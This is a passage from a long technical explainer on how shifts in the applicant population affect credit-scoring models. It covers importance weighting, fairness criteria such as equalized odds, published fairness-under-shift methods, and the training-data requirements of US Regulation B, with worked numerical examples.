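In the three-band example, suppose the method gives a tenth of applicants a 70 percent chance of belonging to the minority and everyone else a 3.3 percent chance. The average of 10 percent is correct, but the fraction is only 0.44. The straight line's 1.7-point gap between the minority and everyone else would appear as about 0.75 points. The minority's new mix would appear as 35/35/30 instead of 60/30/10, and its PSI as 0.42 instead of 1.57. An auditor would still notice the shift but would badly underestimate it. VantageScore's comparison of ZIP codes understated racial differences for the same reason. Adding surnames helps because it spreads the probabilities out.

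The measured gap can also be too large, which happens when the gap among people with the same surname and neighbourhood runs in the opposite direction to the overall gap. Some auditors assign each person to a single group when their estimated probability of belonging to it passes a threshold such as 80 percent. The people who pass tend to live in highly segregated neighbourhoods, so the auditor may mistake an effect of the neighbourhood for an effect of race.

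BISG is also less reliable for some groups than for others. Surnames identify Hispanic and Asian Americans fairly well but distinguish Black from White Americans much less well, so for those two groups the result depends heavily on the address. The probabilities also describe everyone who lives in a place, but the auditor needs probabilities for loan applicants. If Black residents of a neighbourhood apply half as often as White residents with the same surname, the 57 percent in the earlier example should be 40 percent. When a lender changes its marketing and draws different people from the same streets, the census figures stay the same, so the inferred races become less accurate when the auditor needs them to measure the effect of the change.

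## Reweighting old data to match new applicants

When a lender's applicants have changed but people with the same file still default at the same rate, the old loans remain useful but have the wrong mix of borrowers. Importance weighting corrects the mix by counting an old loan more heavily if such borrowers are more common among the new applicants than in the old data, and less heavily if they are rarer. The lender then refits the model using these weights.

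To derive the weights, write L(f(x), y) for the loss from predicting f(x) when the outcome is y. The expected loss in the target population is

E_T[L] = Σ_x Σ_y L(f(x), y) P_T(y | x) p_T(x)

The lender does not yet know P_T(y | x). Covariate shift allows it to use P_S(y | x) instead. It can then multiply and divide by p_S(x), which overlap guarantees is not zero wherever p_T(x) is positive:

E_T[L] = Σ_x Σ_y [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] L(f(x), y) P_S(y | x) p_S(x) = E_S[w(X) L]

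where w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the importance weight. With enough old loans, the model that minimizes the weighted loss also minimizes the loss on new applicants. The source population here is the borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows, so the first step fails if staff approved them for unrecorded reasons.

The same weights apply when a lender chooses between models by testing them on old loans held back from training, as Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. In the three-band example, the straight line typically misses the true default rate by 1.7 percentage points among old borrowers but by 3.0 points in group H, most of whose members are in the high-risk band. An unweighted test would therefore understate the line's error for that group. But Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which weighted tests consistently underestimated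 the error.

### Estimating the ratio

With three bands, the lender can count people in each. With many covariates, it can train a classifier to tell old borrowers from new applicants and convert the classifier's probability p̂(x) that a person is new into a weight. Wang gives the formula

w(x) = [(1 − η) / η] × p̂(x) / [1 − p̂(x)]

where η is the share of new applicants in the pooled data. The first factor removes the effect of having more old records than new ones. Suppose a lender pools 10,000 old loans with 2,000 applicants from group H. The high-risk band then holds 1,000 old borrowers and 1,200 new applicants, so the odds of being new are 1.2. Multiplying by 10,000/2,000 gives a weight of 6, which is also the ratio of the band's shares, 60 percent to 10 percent.

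Other methods estimate the ratio without a classifier. The simplest is to weight the old borrowers so that their averages equal the new applicants', but different populations can have the same averages. For example, Group H's average band number is 1.5, the same as that of a population split equally between the high-risk and middle bands. Kernel mean matching avoids this problem by matching many more features of the two distributions.

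The Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) picks the weights that bring the reweighted old distribution closest to the new one, using a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Least-Squares Importance Fitting (LSIF) minimizes the squared error of the estimated ratio r̂. The true ratio is unknown, but after expanding the square, the only part that depends on r̂ is

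(average of r̂² over old borrowers) − 2 × (average of r̂ over new applicants)

which the lender can calculate. Kimura and Hino warn that estimates of the ratio become much less accurate when the two populations are far apart, which is when a lender would most want to use them.

### Where the error goes

Suppose the lender weights its old loans to match group H, whose risk the straight line understates.

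| | Weight | True default rate | Original line | Reweighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk band | 6 | 20% | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| Middle band | 0.75 | 10% | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Low-risk band | 0.2 | 8% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Average error for group H | | | 1.7 points too low | 0 |
| Average error for group M | | | 1.0 point too high | 1.3 points too high |

Group H's average error disappears, but group M's grows. The line is still straight, so moving it closer to the truth in the high-risk band moves it further away in the other two. Borrowers in the low-risk band, who were half of the old customers, now look 3.2 points safer than they are.

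If the lender weighted the loans to match group M instead, the model would estimate that group's risk correctly but understate group H's by 2.0 points. Weighting the loans therefore moves a misspecified model's error from one group to another, so the lender's choice of target population determines which group's risk is misestimated.

Fitting a separate default rate for each band removes the error for both groups. Weighting then has no effect, because every loan in a band has the same weight, which leaves the band's average unchanged. The more flexible model is the better remedy if the lender has enough loans to fit it.

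Even flexible models can have the wrong form. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied kernel ridge regression, a method with versions that fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. They proved that, as data accumulate, the fit approaches the curve closest to the truth among those the chosen version can produce. If that version can produce the true curve, any reasonable weights lead to it. Otherwise, the closest curve depends on the weights.

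In a simulation of covariate shift in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), weighting improved a quadratic model that was too simple for the data but made no difference to a cubic model of the right form.

### The cost of large weights

A loan with a weight of 6 counts six times, but it still records what only one borrower did. The effective sample size measures the resulting loss of information:

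n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For 10,000 old loans with the weights above, this is 10,000² / 38,450, or about 2,600. An average estimated from the weighted loans is about as precise as one from 2,600 equally weighted loans, which is 26 percent of the original number.

Weighting can therefore make a model worse when the lender has few old loans. In this example, it reduces the typical error in group H's average only if the lender has more than about 800 old loans.

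A lender can compromise by limiting the weights. Clipping caps them at a chosen maximum. Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Relative weights replace the ratio with

p_T(x) / [(1 − λ) p_S(x) + λ p_T(x)]

which can never exceed 1/λ. The table applies each method to group H, using λ = 0.5 for the second and third. The typical errors combine the line's systematic error with chance.

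| | Weights (high, middle, low) | Effective size of 10,000 loans | Line's systematic error | Typical error, 500 loans | Typical error, 10,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1, 1, 1 | 10,000 | −1.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Relative | 1.71, 0.86, 0.33 | 7,200 | −0.8 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Flattened | 2.45, 0.87, 0.45 | 6,600 | −0.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Clipped at 3 | 3, 0.75, 0.2 | 4,300 | −0.3 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
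| Full weights | 6, 0.75, 0.2 | 2,600 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The best cap on the weights depends on the number of loans. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that if the cap rises at a suitable rate as data accumulate, a model trained with clipped weights learns almost as fast as it would without any shift, even when the true weights have no upper limit. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) proposes averaging models fitted with different degrees of weighting, so that the lender does not have to choose a single degree.

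Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive a formula for how far to go when only the groups' shares have changed (demographic shift). Let π_S and π_T be a minority's shares of the old and new populations, and let λ now be the total weight of its loans in training. With n₁ minority loans and n₀ others, the extra loss in the target population is at most

a(λ − π_T)² + c[λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀]

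The first term is the cost of training for the wrong mix. The constant a is larger when the two groups need different models. The second term is the cost of sampling error, with c a constant that depends on the model. Completing the square shows that the second term is smallest when λ = π_S, so the best compromise lies between the two shares:

λ* = (1 − γ)π_T + γπ_S, where γ = b/(a + b) and b = c(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

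A lender would not know a and c, so Asiaee and Aryan suggest choosing γ by testing several values on held-back data. In a simulation with 2,000 cases, where the minority's share rose from 10 to 50 percent, the best λ was about 0.30, halfway between the two shares.

The gains on real data were small. Asiaee and Aryan used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Their training sets were 10 percent women, while the target group was half women. Accuracy was 82.8 percent without weights and 83.1 percent with the compromise. With 500 training cases, five of them women, full weighting gave 81.3 percent and the compromise 82.3, but the unweighted model did almost as well at 82.1. The compromise mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that full weighting can cause.

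The formula also minimizes average loss over everyone, not the minority's loss. A small n₁ makes γ large, so the smallest groups get the least correction. This may be right for overall accuracy, but a lender worried about a particular group should check that group's error separately.

### Tests on loans

Qian and colleagues made an early attempt to use these ideas in credit scoring. They used adversarial validation, another name for the classifier that distinguishes old cases from new ones. They trained a model on 247,276 Lending Club loans made between January 2018 and June 2019 and tested it on 29,409 made over the following 15 months. The classifier separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.968. The last three rows of the table show the three ways they tried using its probabilities.

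| Use of the old loans | AUC on the later loans |
|---|---|
| All loans, equally weighted | 0.7237 |
| Only loans made from February 2018 | 0.7256 |
| All loans, weighted by the classifier's probability | 0.7202 |
| Only the 75 percent most like the later loans | 0.7315 |
| All loans for training, but only the 40 percent most like the later loans for validation | 0.7327 |

The last method uses the similar loans to decide when to stop adding decision trees to the model. It raised the AUC by 0.009, but a lender should expect a smaller gain. Qian and colleagues tried 20 similarity cut-offs and reported the one that did best on the test loans. Each of the method's models also trained on about 92 percent of the old loans, compared with 80 percent in the first row, which may explain some of the gain. A lender in July 2019 also would not have had the files of people who applied a year later.

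Weighting itself slightly lowered the AUC, but Qian and colleagues did not test full importance weights. They used the classifier's raw probability p̂ instead of its odds, which amounts to using relative weights with λ = η, here about 0.11. The classifier may also have picked up differences that have little to do with risk. Its inputs included each loan's grade and interest rate, and if Lending Club changed its rates for a given grade, the two together would show roughly when it made the loan. The data also left out the 76 percent of loans without a final outcome. Later loans had had less time to finish, so this filter may have created part of the shift.

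Kozodoi and colleagues later tested reweighting on a better target population, the applicants whom Monedo approved at random. They compared ten sets of weights, including versions of KLIEP and LSIF. Six raised the AUC, by at most 0.006, and four lowered it. Without weights, the default rate among approved applicants was 23.9 percent. Four sets lowered it, to 23.5 percent at best, and the other six raised it, to 25.7 percent at worst. All ten made the predicted probabilities less accurate, as measured by their average squared error.

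These results probably understate how much well-constructed weights can help. Kozodoi and colleagues rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the range. This would turn weights of 6, 0.75 and 0.2 into 1, 0.09 and 0, dropping the low-risk band from training. The printed formula for the set with the lowest default rate also divides the number of accepted borrowers by the number of target applicants, which is the reverse of an importance weight. Still, even well-constructed weights should in theory bring only small gains here, because the model was very flexible and Monedo's approvals were automatic.

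Weighting also did little to improve evaluation. It reduced the typical error in the estimated default rate from 3.6 to 3.2 percentage points, but raised the error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.128.

Shoeibi and colleagues did not test weighting, but their results suggest how much it could help. At best, weighting makes old loans resemble a sample of new ones, so the performance of a model trained on real outcomes from the target population is a rough upper limit. For Lending Club's 2016 loans, such a model had an average AUC only 0.013 higher than one trained on 2013 loans. For credit card refinancing loans in 2013, a model trained on the same type of loan did no better than one trained on debt consolidation loans, although it had only a third as much training data. Weighting therefore had little room to improve the ranking in either case. These tests did not compare errors between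 groups, so they do not show how much weighting would shift errors from one group of real borrowers to another.

### What old loans cannot supply

If the lender has never lent to anyone in the high-risk band, the weight for that band is 60 percent divided by zero, which is undefined. The lender can still weight its loans in the other two bands, but a straight line fits two default rates exactly whatever the weights are, so its prediction for the high-risk band will still be much too low.

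Very weak overlap is almost as bad. If 5 of the 10,000 old loans are in the high-risk band, each gets a weight of 1,200, and the effective sample size is about 14. Clipping these weights would make the refitted model more stable, but it would hide how little the lender knows about high-risk applicants. The lender can easily find this problem by checking the largest weights before clipping them. For new products with no counterpart in the old data, Wang recommends separate monitoring and, where necessary, separate cut-offs or temporary limits on lending.

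Weighting also fails when the default rate at a given x has changed, because it applies the old rates to the new mix of applicants. Models trained on Lending Club's 2013 loans predicted almost none of the later rise in defaults. Weighting those loans to resemble 2016 borrowers would therefore have left their default rate close to 15.6 percent, while the actual rate in 2016 was 23.3 percent.

If the change was label shift, the right weights depend on the outcome, not the covariates. In the Lending Club case, each defaulter from 2013 would get a weight of 23.3/15.6, or 1.49, and each repayer a weight of 76.7/84.4, or 0.91. In the simulation that compared quadratic and cubic models, omitting such weights under label shift increased the error even when the model had the right form. A lender therefore has to know which kind of shift it faces before choosing weights.

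Weighting can correct part of the error when the default rate at a given x changes only because the model leaves out a variable. In the earlier thin-file example, newcomers' share of applicants rose from 20 to 60 percent. Their files looked the same as those of young locals, so weights based on the files would all equal 1, and the model would still predict an average default rate of 13 percent when the new average is 9. If the lender has recorded who is a newcomer, it can give newcomers' old loans a weight of 3 and young locals' a weight of 0.5, even if newcomer status is not an input to the model. The refitted model then predicts the correct average of 9 percent, though its estimate is still wrong for both groups.

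## Keeping errors balanced across groups when the population changes

Importance weighting optimizes accuracy across all new applicants together, so most of the remaining error can fall on one group. Other methods are also designed to keep the lender's decisions balanced between groups after the population changes. These methods differ in how they define balance and in what the lender must know about the new applicants, especially their group membership.

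### Three definitions of balance

As before, D = 1 means that the lender approves an applicant and Y = 1 means default. Three criteria are common, stated here for the target population:

- Demographic parity: P_T(D = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. The lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: P_T(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) is the same for every group. The lender approves the same share of each group's good payers.
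- Equalized odds: P_T(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group, both for y = 0 and for y = 1. The lender approves the same share of each group's good payers and the same share of each group's defaulters.

Each criterion depends on the population as well as the model, so an unchanged model can meet it on old data and fail it on new data. Suppose groups M and H in the three-band example both started with the old borrowers' mix and then moved to their new mixes. The lender knows the exact default rates and refuses only borrowers in the high-risk band.

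| | Either group before | Group M after | Group H after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Good payers approved | 91% | 91% | 43% |
| Defaulters approved | 80% | 81% | 24% |

All three criteria held exactly before the shift, and each now fails by about 50 percentage points. A group-blind lender could equalise approval rates here only by treating the high-risk and middle bands alike, even though their risks are 20 percent and 10 percent.

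Under label shift within each group, any fixed rule keeps approving the same share of the group's good payers and the same share of its defaulters. A rule that meets equal opportunity or equalized odds before the shift therefore still meets it afterward, even if default rates rise more in one group than in another. Asiaee and Aryan prove this and conclude that equalized odds is an attractive criterion where such changes are likely.

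Under label shift, error rates can stay equal across groups even though the model understates one group's risk. Suppose both groups have the old mix and group H's default rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent through label shift. The lender still approves 91 percent of good payers and 80 percent of defaulters in each group. But the true default rates in group H's three bands are now 36, 20 and 16 percent, so the model understates the risk of everyone in the group. If the lender corrected its estimates and kept its 10 percent limit, it would refuse everyone in group H while still approving most of the other group, and equalized odds would fail.

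### How far a gap can grow

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate the most that a gap can grow if each group's population changes by no more than a given amount. For demographic parity, let β_a be the share of group a that the lender approved in the source population, and let ω_a(x) = p_T(x | a)/p_S(x | a) be the importance weight within the group. For two groups, the bound is

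gap in T ≤ gap in S + Σ_a √(β_a(1 − β_a) × Var_S[ω_a])

The change in a group's approval rate equals the covariance between ω_a and approval among its old members. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Approval is either 0 or 1, so its variance is β_a(1 − β_a).

In the example above, the old gap is zero and β is 0.9 in both groups. Group H's weights are 6, 0.75 and 0.2, with a variance of 2.85, so its term is √(0.09 × 2.85), or 51 percentage points. Group M's weights are 1, 2 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.72, so its term is 25 points. The new gap can therefore be at most 76 points, and the actual gap is 50.

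The bound is nearly exact for group H, because most of its shift moved people across the cut-off. It is much too high for group M, because that group's shift moved people between two bands that the lender approves. The bound is also looser when both groups' approval rates move in the same direction, because it adds the two changes even if they cancel.

A lender that has the new applicants' files and knows their groups can check demographic parity directly by running the model and counting approvals in each group, so it doesn't need a bound. To check equal opportunity, it also needs the default rate at each x, which, under covariate shift, it can take from old loans. The bound is more useful earlier, when a lender is considering a new market and can only guess how different the applicants will be.

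Chen and colleagues also give a bound for label shift. Each group adds a term to the bound: the change in its default rate multiplied by the difference between the share of good payers approved and the share of defaulters approved. When group H's default rate doubled, its term was 10 points times 0.11, or 1.1 points, exactly how much its approval rate fell. The approval rate would have changed more under a scorecard that better separated good payers from defaulters.

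### Reweighting when group membership is missing

Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, studied lenders and insurers that enter a new market and know people's groups in either the old population or the new one, but not both. They aimed for equal average scores across groups, a goal related to demographic parity.

Their first method needs data on group membership only for old borrowers. It starts from the ordinary importance weights and changes them as little as possible until the groups' weighted repayment rates differ by no more than a chosen amount δ. Each group's share of the total weight stays the same. Suppose that, after importance weighting, 92 percent of one group's loans and 84 percent of another's were repaid, and δ is 5 points. The method shifts weight from repayers to defaulters in the first group, or from defaulters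 to repayers in the second, until the difference is 5 points. The lender can then use the new weights to train any model that accepts them.

Equalizing repayment rates across groups in the training data narrows the gap in errors between them, but it misstates how often at least one group repays. This may be a correction if the recorded difference in repayment came from biased data, but if the difference is real, the model learns the wrong level of risk.

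The second method needs group membership for new applicants only, and works by trial and adjustment:

1. Give every old loan a starting weight and fit the model.
2. Score the new applicants and measure the differences between the groups' average scores.
3. Calculate how a small change in each old loan's weight would alter the fitted model, and through it both the prediction loss and the differences in step 2.
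4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss plus λ times the squared differences, and repeat.

The loss in the last step uses importance weights, and a larger λ gives more priority to equal scores.

Coston and colleagues tested both methods on data modelled on the records of an African lender that offers loans by mobile phone. The model predicted repayment from six months of airtime use and money transfers. They trained it in one East African country, tested it in another, and compared four groups defined by sex and by age above or below 35. The lender approved anyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 75 percent.

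| Training | AUC in the new country | Largest gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| On the new country's own loans | 0.658 | 14.5 points |
| On old loans, unweighted | 0.642 | 8.1 points |
| On old loans with importance weights | 0.639 | 7.2 points |
| First method (groups known in old data) | 0.630 | 3.3 points |
| Second method (groups known in new data) | 0.639 | 4.4 points |

The second method roughly halved the gap with almost no loss of AUC, though Coston and colleagues report no margins of error. The most accurate model had the largest gap. Repayment rates in the new country differed by up to 9.2 points between groups, and a model that predicts repayment better will tend to reflect such differences. A small gap in approvals may therefore be partly due to the model predicting repayment less accurately.

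The insurance experiment used a national survey of medical spending, treating people who earned less than $21,000 as the old market and everyone else as the new one. The models predicted who would have high costs, and the groups compared were Black and white men and women. With an unadjusted model, the share of people above the cut-off differed by up to 30.2 points between groups. Importance weights alone reduced this gap to 21.1 points and the first method reduced it to 14.3, while AUC fell only from 0.799 to 0.788. The second method, with a very large λ, reduced the gap to 3.4 points but lowered AUC to 0.708.

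These results are old, and the tests measured only approval or prediction rates, not whether good payers in each group had an equal chance of getting a loan.

### Training against the worst case

Importance weights become unstable when overlap is weak. Rezaei and colleagues avoid them by setting up a contest between the model and an imaginary adversary. The model predicts each new applicant's chance of repaying. The adversary picks the repayment probabilities that would make those predictions look worst, but its choices must reproduce certain averages in the old data, such as those linking income to repayment. The model that does best in this contest, before any fairness requirement, has the form

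log odds of repaying = [p_S(x) / p_T(x)] × (θ·x)

The ratio is the reciprocal of the importance weight. It is small for types of applicant that were rare among old borrowers, which pulls their predictions towards 50 percent. Applicants with no counterpart in the old data get exactly 50 percent. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but a lender with a 10 percent limit on default risk would refuse all of them. If it used this model to enter a new market, it could turn away most of the people it hoped to reach.

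Rezaei and colleagues add equal opportunity by penalising the difference between the groups' shares of good payers approved. Nobody yet knows which applicants are good payers, so the method uses the adversary's probabilities in place of the outcomes. The algorithm searches for the penalty size that makes the expected difference zero. It needs group membership for both old borrowers and new applicants, and the finished model uses group membership as an input.

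They justify the added complexity by saying that importance weighting has no guarantee of bounded error even for two normal distributions with equal variance and slightly different means. This overstates the problem, because the quantity they require to be finite is finite in that case. When the means are one standard deviation apart, it is about 2.7, which reduces the effective sample size to 37 percent of the original.

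Their only credit test used 1,000 German records, with gender as the group. They drew source and target sets of 400 records each, at three degrees of shift. Their method had the smallest average gap in equal opportunity at every degree, and its prediction errors were close to those of the other methods. Most of the other methods' gaps widened as the shift grew. This is encouraging, but the sampling guaranteed that the covariate shift assumption held. On a dataset about drug use, the results also depended heavily on how well the researchers had estimated the density ratios.

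Casas, Mues and Yu (2024), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimisation Approach to Fair Credit Scoring*, use another kind of worst case that requires no data on new applicants. They consider every population within a distance ρ of the training data, where distance is the cost of turning one set of borrowers into another by altering their recorded facts, groups or outcomes. The model then minimises the largest value, over all those populations, of

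average loss + η × (difference between groups)

With ρ = 0 and η = 0, this is ordinary logistic regression. The difference in the formula compares the average log predicted default risk of young and older defaulters. It is therefore a version of equal opportunity for people who default, and does not measure how the model treats people who repay.

Casas and colleagues tested the method on five public credit datasets. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary logistic regression first, then for the robust model with the fairness penalty. The error-rate gap is the half-difference measure that Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann used in 2021.

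| Dataset | AUC | Difference in log risk among defaulters | Error-rate gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.763 → 0.759 | 0.219 → 0.088 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Home Credit | 0.722 → 0.721 | 0.778 → 0.002 | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.701 → 0.700 | 0.197 → 0.001 | 0.6 → 0.3 |
| PAKDD contest data | 0.585 → 0.587 | 0.055 → 0.002 | 0.7 → 1.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.642 → 0.710 | 0.338 → 0.000 | 8.6 → 1.0 |

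The method shrinks all the predictions towards one another, which automatically reduces the difference shown in the middle column. A model whose predictions all lay between 9.99 and 10.01 percent would score almost zero on this measure and could still rank borrowers well, but it would be useless for setting prices. Casas and colleagues themselves warn that the measure makes such models look better than they are. The error-rate gap improved clearly on only one dataset, and there the robust model without a fairness penalty did equally well.

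The evidence on shift is even weaker. The method assumes that the shares of young and older defaulters and good payers stay as they were in training. Casas and colleagues tested robustness by removing young good payers from the training data, which changed those shares, so the method's guarantee did not apply to the test. They concluded that the results were not enough to show that the robust models deteriorated significantly less. The computation required also grows so fast with sample size that they cut the four larger datasets to 5,000 records each, and they call the method ineffective in practice for now.

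### Choosing stable facts from a causal graph

A lender may know nothing about its future applicants and still have a good idea of what could change. Singh and colleagues put that knowledge into a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and add a node for the change of population that points to whatever the change would alter. They then look for a set of facts that meets two conditions:

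- Given these facts, the default rate is the same in both populations.
- Within each group, these facts have the same distribution in both populations. For equal opportunity, this has to hold only among good payers. For equalized odds, it has to hold among good payers and among defaulters separately.

The algorithm ranks every possible set of variables by its error on old loans, picks the most accurate set that meets both conditions according to the graph, and trains a model on it with the chosen fairness criterion. If no set qualifies, it returns no model. Fifteen candidate variables give 32,768 sets, so a lender would have to narrow the list of variables first.

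In the paper's credit example, the proportions of people in each group defined by a protected characteristic change, and this change affects default only through that characteristic. Including the characteristic in the model blocks the effect, as including newcomer status would in the thin-file example.

A group-blind lender cannot use that solution. But if only the groups' shares of the population change, any fixed rule still approves the same percentage of each group's good payers, and the same percentage of its defaulters, as before. Only the risk estimates become inaccurate.

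The second condition severely limits the method. In the three-band example the mix changed within each group, so no set of facts would qualify. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot handle changes in the direct causes of the outcome without stronger assumptions. The lender also cannot test most of the conditions until it has outcomes from the new population, so the result depends on the graph being correct.

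The approach makes more sense when one field in the file has become unreliable. In the earlier example, where a marketing campaign added a credit enquiry to every record, the lender would use the graph to decide to drop enquiries and keep the other fields. Singh and colleagues tested a similar case with about 24,000 hospital patients, predicting kidney injury when half of the new patients were missing results for one blood test. Leaving out that test and training for equalized odds reduced the fairness violation by 47 percent and lowered a measure of ranking accuracy by 0.8 percent. They did not test the method on loans.

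### Adjusting decisions when default rates shift by group

Asiaee and Aryan address label shift of different sizes in different groups. Their algorithm restores demographic parity before any new loan has defaulted:

1. Estimate each group's new default rate from the files of its new applicants.
2. Multiply the odds of default of everyone in the group by the factor that matches the change in its default rate.
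3. Set a separate cut-off for each group so that the lender approves the same share of each. Try several shares and keep the one with the lowest estimated error.

One way to do the first step is to work backwards from the refusal rate. In the label shift example, the old rule refuses 8.9 percent of good payers and 20 percent of defaulters. If it now refuses 11.1 percent of group H, the group's default rate must be (11.1 − 8.9)/(20 − 8.9), or about 20 percent. But with 1,000 applicants from the group, the standard error of that estimate is about 9 percentage points, because the three bands separate defaulters from good payers poorly.

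The calculation also assumes label shift, and more data cannot solve that problem. If covariate shift had produced the same files, the group's true default rate would be 10.1 percent. The applicants' files are identical in the two cases, so the lender cannot tell from them whether the default rate has doubled or hardly moved.

In a simulation, the algorithm reduced the gap in approval rates from 10.6 to 2.0 points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Using separate cut-offs without correcting the estimates reduced the gap to 2.3 points, so the first two steps added very little to parity. The gap in equalized odds rose from 2.9 to about 15 points. On census records, with the groups' rates of high income reset to 15 and 40 percent, the gap fell from 18.9 to 1.3 points and accuracy from 84.6 to 82.1 percent. The experiments used no loan data.

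The lender would have to repeat the adjustment after every such shift. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative rule cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after the default rates change, unless the changes offset each other exactly.

### What a lender has to know

*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 11 methods that address covariate shift alone, and only two of them use data from the target population. Lenders usually have such data, but group membership is harder to obtain, and the methods need it at different points.

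| Method | Old borrowers' groups | New applicants' groups, for training | Each applicant's group, for the decision | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coston and colleagues, first method | Yes | No | No | New applicants' files |
| Coston and colleagues, second method | No | Yes | No | New applicants' files |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | New applicants' files |
| Casas and colleagues | Yes | No | No | A limit on the size of the shift |
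| Singh and colleagues | Yes | No | Depends on the graph | A causal graph |
| Asiaee and Aryan | Yes | Yes | Yes | New applicants' files, and label shift within groups |

A lender barred from using group membership in its decisions could use both reweighting methods and the robust method of Casas and colleagues, because the finished model takes only the recorded facts as input. It could use the causal graph only if some set of facts without group membership met both conditions. The other two methods require each applicant's group. If the lender also cannot use group membership in training, it cannot fully apply any of the six methods and is left with plain importance weighting, a more flexible model or better covariates.

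Three methods remain possible when the bar covers only decisions. The second reweighting method looks the most practical of these because it needs only a sample of new applicants whose groups are known. Coston and colleagues suggest that firms could take group membership from a related dataset such as the American Community Survey, a large census survey. That survey contains no credit records, so it would help only with a model built on facts such as income and occupation.

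A lender could also infer race from surnames and addresses, but it would then measure the gap between groups badly. With the accuracy assumed in the earlier example, a lender that adjusted its weights until the measured gap in average scores fell to 2 points could still have a true gap of about 4.5 points.

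## What law and bank supervision require of training data

The law restricts which of these methods a lender may use and sets requirements for the data behind a score. Some of these requirements come close to prohibiting covariate shift, because the people in the training data must resemble the people the lender will score.

One example shows how much each rule achieves. A lender buys a score that another company built from data on other lenders' customers, and uses it in a new market. The score is the straight-line model from the three-band example. Nine tenths of the new applicants have the same mix of risk bands as the customers used to build it, and the other tenth have the riskier mix of group H. The lender approves everyone and sets interest rates by predicted risk. The score understates the risk of the riskier minority by an average of 1.7 percentage points, yet the PSI for all applicants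 together is only 0.024.

### Regulation B's test of a scoring system

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B (12 CFR Part 1002). Under the regulation, a credit scoring system must meet four conditions to qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound."

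| Condition | What it means for the purchased score |
|---|---|
| The data compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period | Other lenders' applicants are acceptable, and no fixed number of years makes the data too old |
| The developer built the system to evaluate creditworthiness for the legitimate business interests of the lender using it | A score for predicting who answers advertisements would not qualify |
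| The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it | The lender needs evidence of this from the seller |
| Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive ability | The lender is responsible for doing this with data on its own customers |

None of the four directly requires the sample to resemble the lender's own applicants, but the need to validate the system does so indirectly. A lender that cannot validate a borrowed system on its own experience at the start must do so once it has enough. If the system fails validation, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it still qualifies for others. The lender in the example can therefore use the score in its new market straight away and test it when the loans mature.

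The official commentary, which the CFPB reissued in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), sets no timetable for revalidation. It suggests that a lender could check its scoring system by calculating the delinquency rate in each score interval or by comparing recent applicants with the population used to validate the system.

Comparing the applicants would not reveal the error in this case, but comparing predicted and observed default rates could, if the lender has enough mature loans. With 10,000 loans, about 1,500 would be in the high-risk band, where the score predicts a default rate of 16.4 percent and the true rate is 20 percent. That difference is more than three standard errors, so the lender would probably notice it. With 1,000 loans, the difference would be only about one standard error, and the lender would probably miss it. A lender that noticed the difference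 could replace each band's prediction with the observed rate, which would also remove most of the minority's error without anyone knowing who belongs to the minority.

Meeting the four conditions gives a lender the narrow legal benefit of using age as a predictive variable, but the lender still may not count age against anyone who is 62 or older. If a scorecard gives its most favorable age points, say 35, to people between 50 and 61, applicants 62 or older must also get at least 35. A system that does not meet all four conditions is legally "judgmental," and a lender using one may consider age only to judge a specific element of creditworthiness.

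A lender whose credit score leaves out age therefore loses very little if the score fails the four conditions. The lender may keep using it, and Regulation B has no separate rule against lending based on unrepresentative data. The conditions are still current, since the CFPB's 2026 amendment changed only a passage of the commentary on them.

### The end of disparate-impact liability in Regulation B

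Until July 2026, Regulation B also provided for disparate-impact liability, which it called the "effects test" and which could apply to a bad score. A neutral practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, even without proof that the lender intended to discriminate. The lender had a defense if the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

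This rule concerned unequal outcomes, not unequal errors, but an error in the score weakened the lender's defense. Suppose a lender sets prices for everyone with a thin credit file based on a default risk of 9 percent, although recent immigrants default at 5 percent. Immigrants could have argued that a score using repayment records from their countries of origin would predict default more accurately and give them lower prices. A lender can hardly have a business need for the less accurate score unless the better one costs too much. The lender could have defended an accurate score much more easily, even if it produced the same gap in prices.

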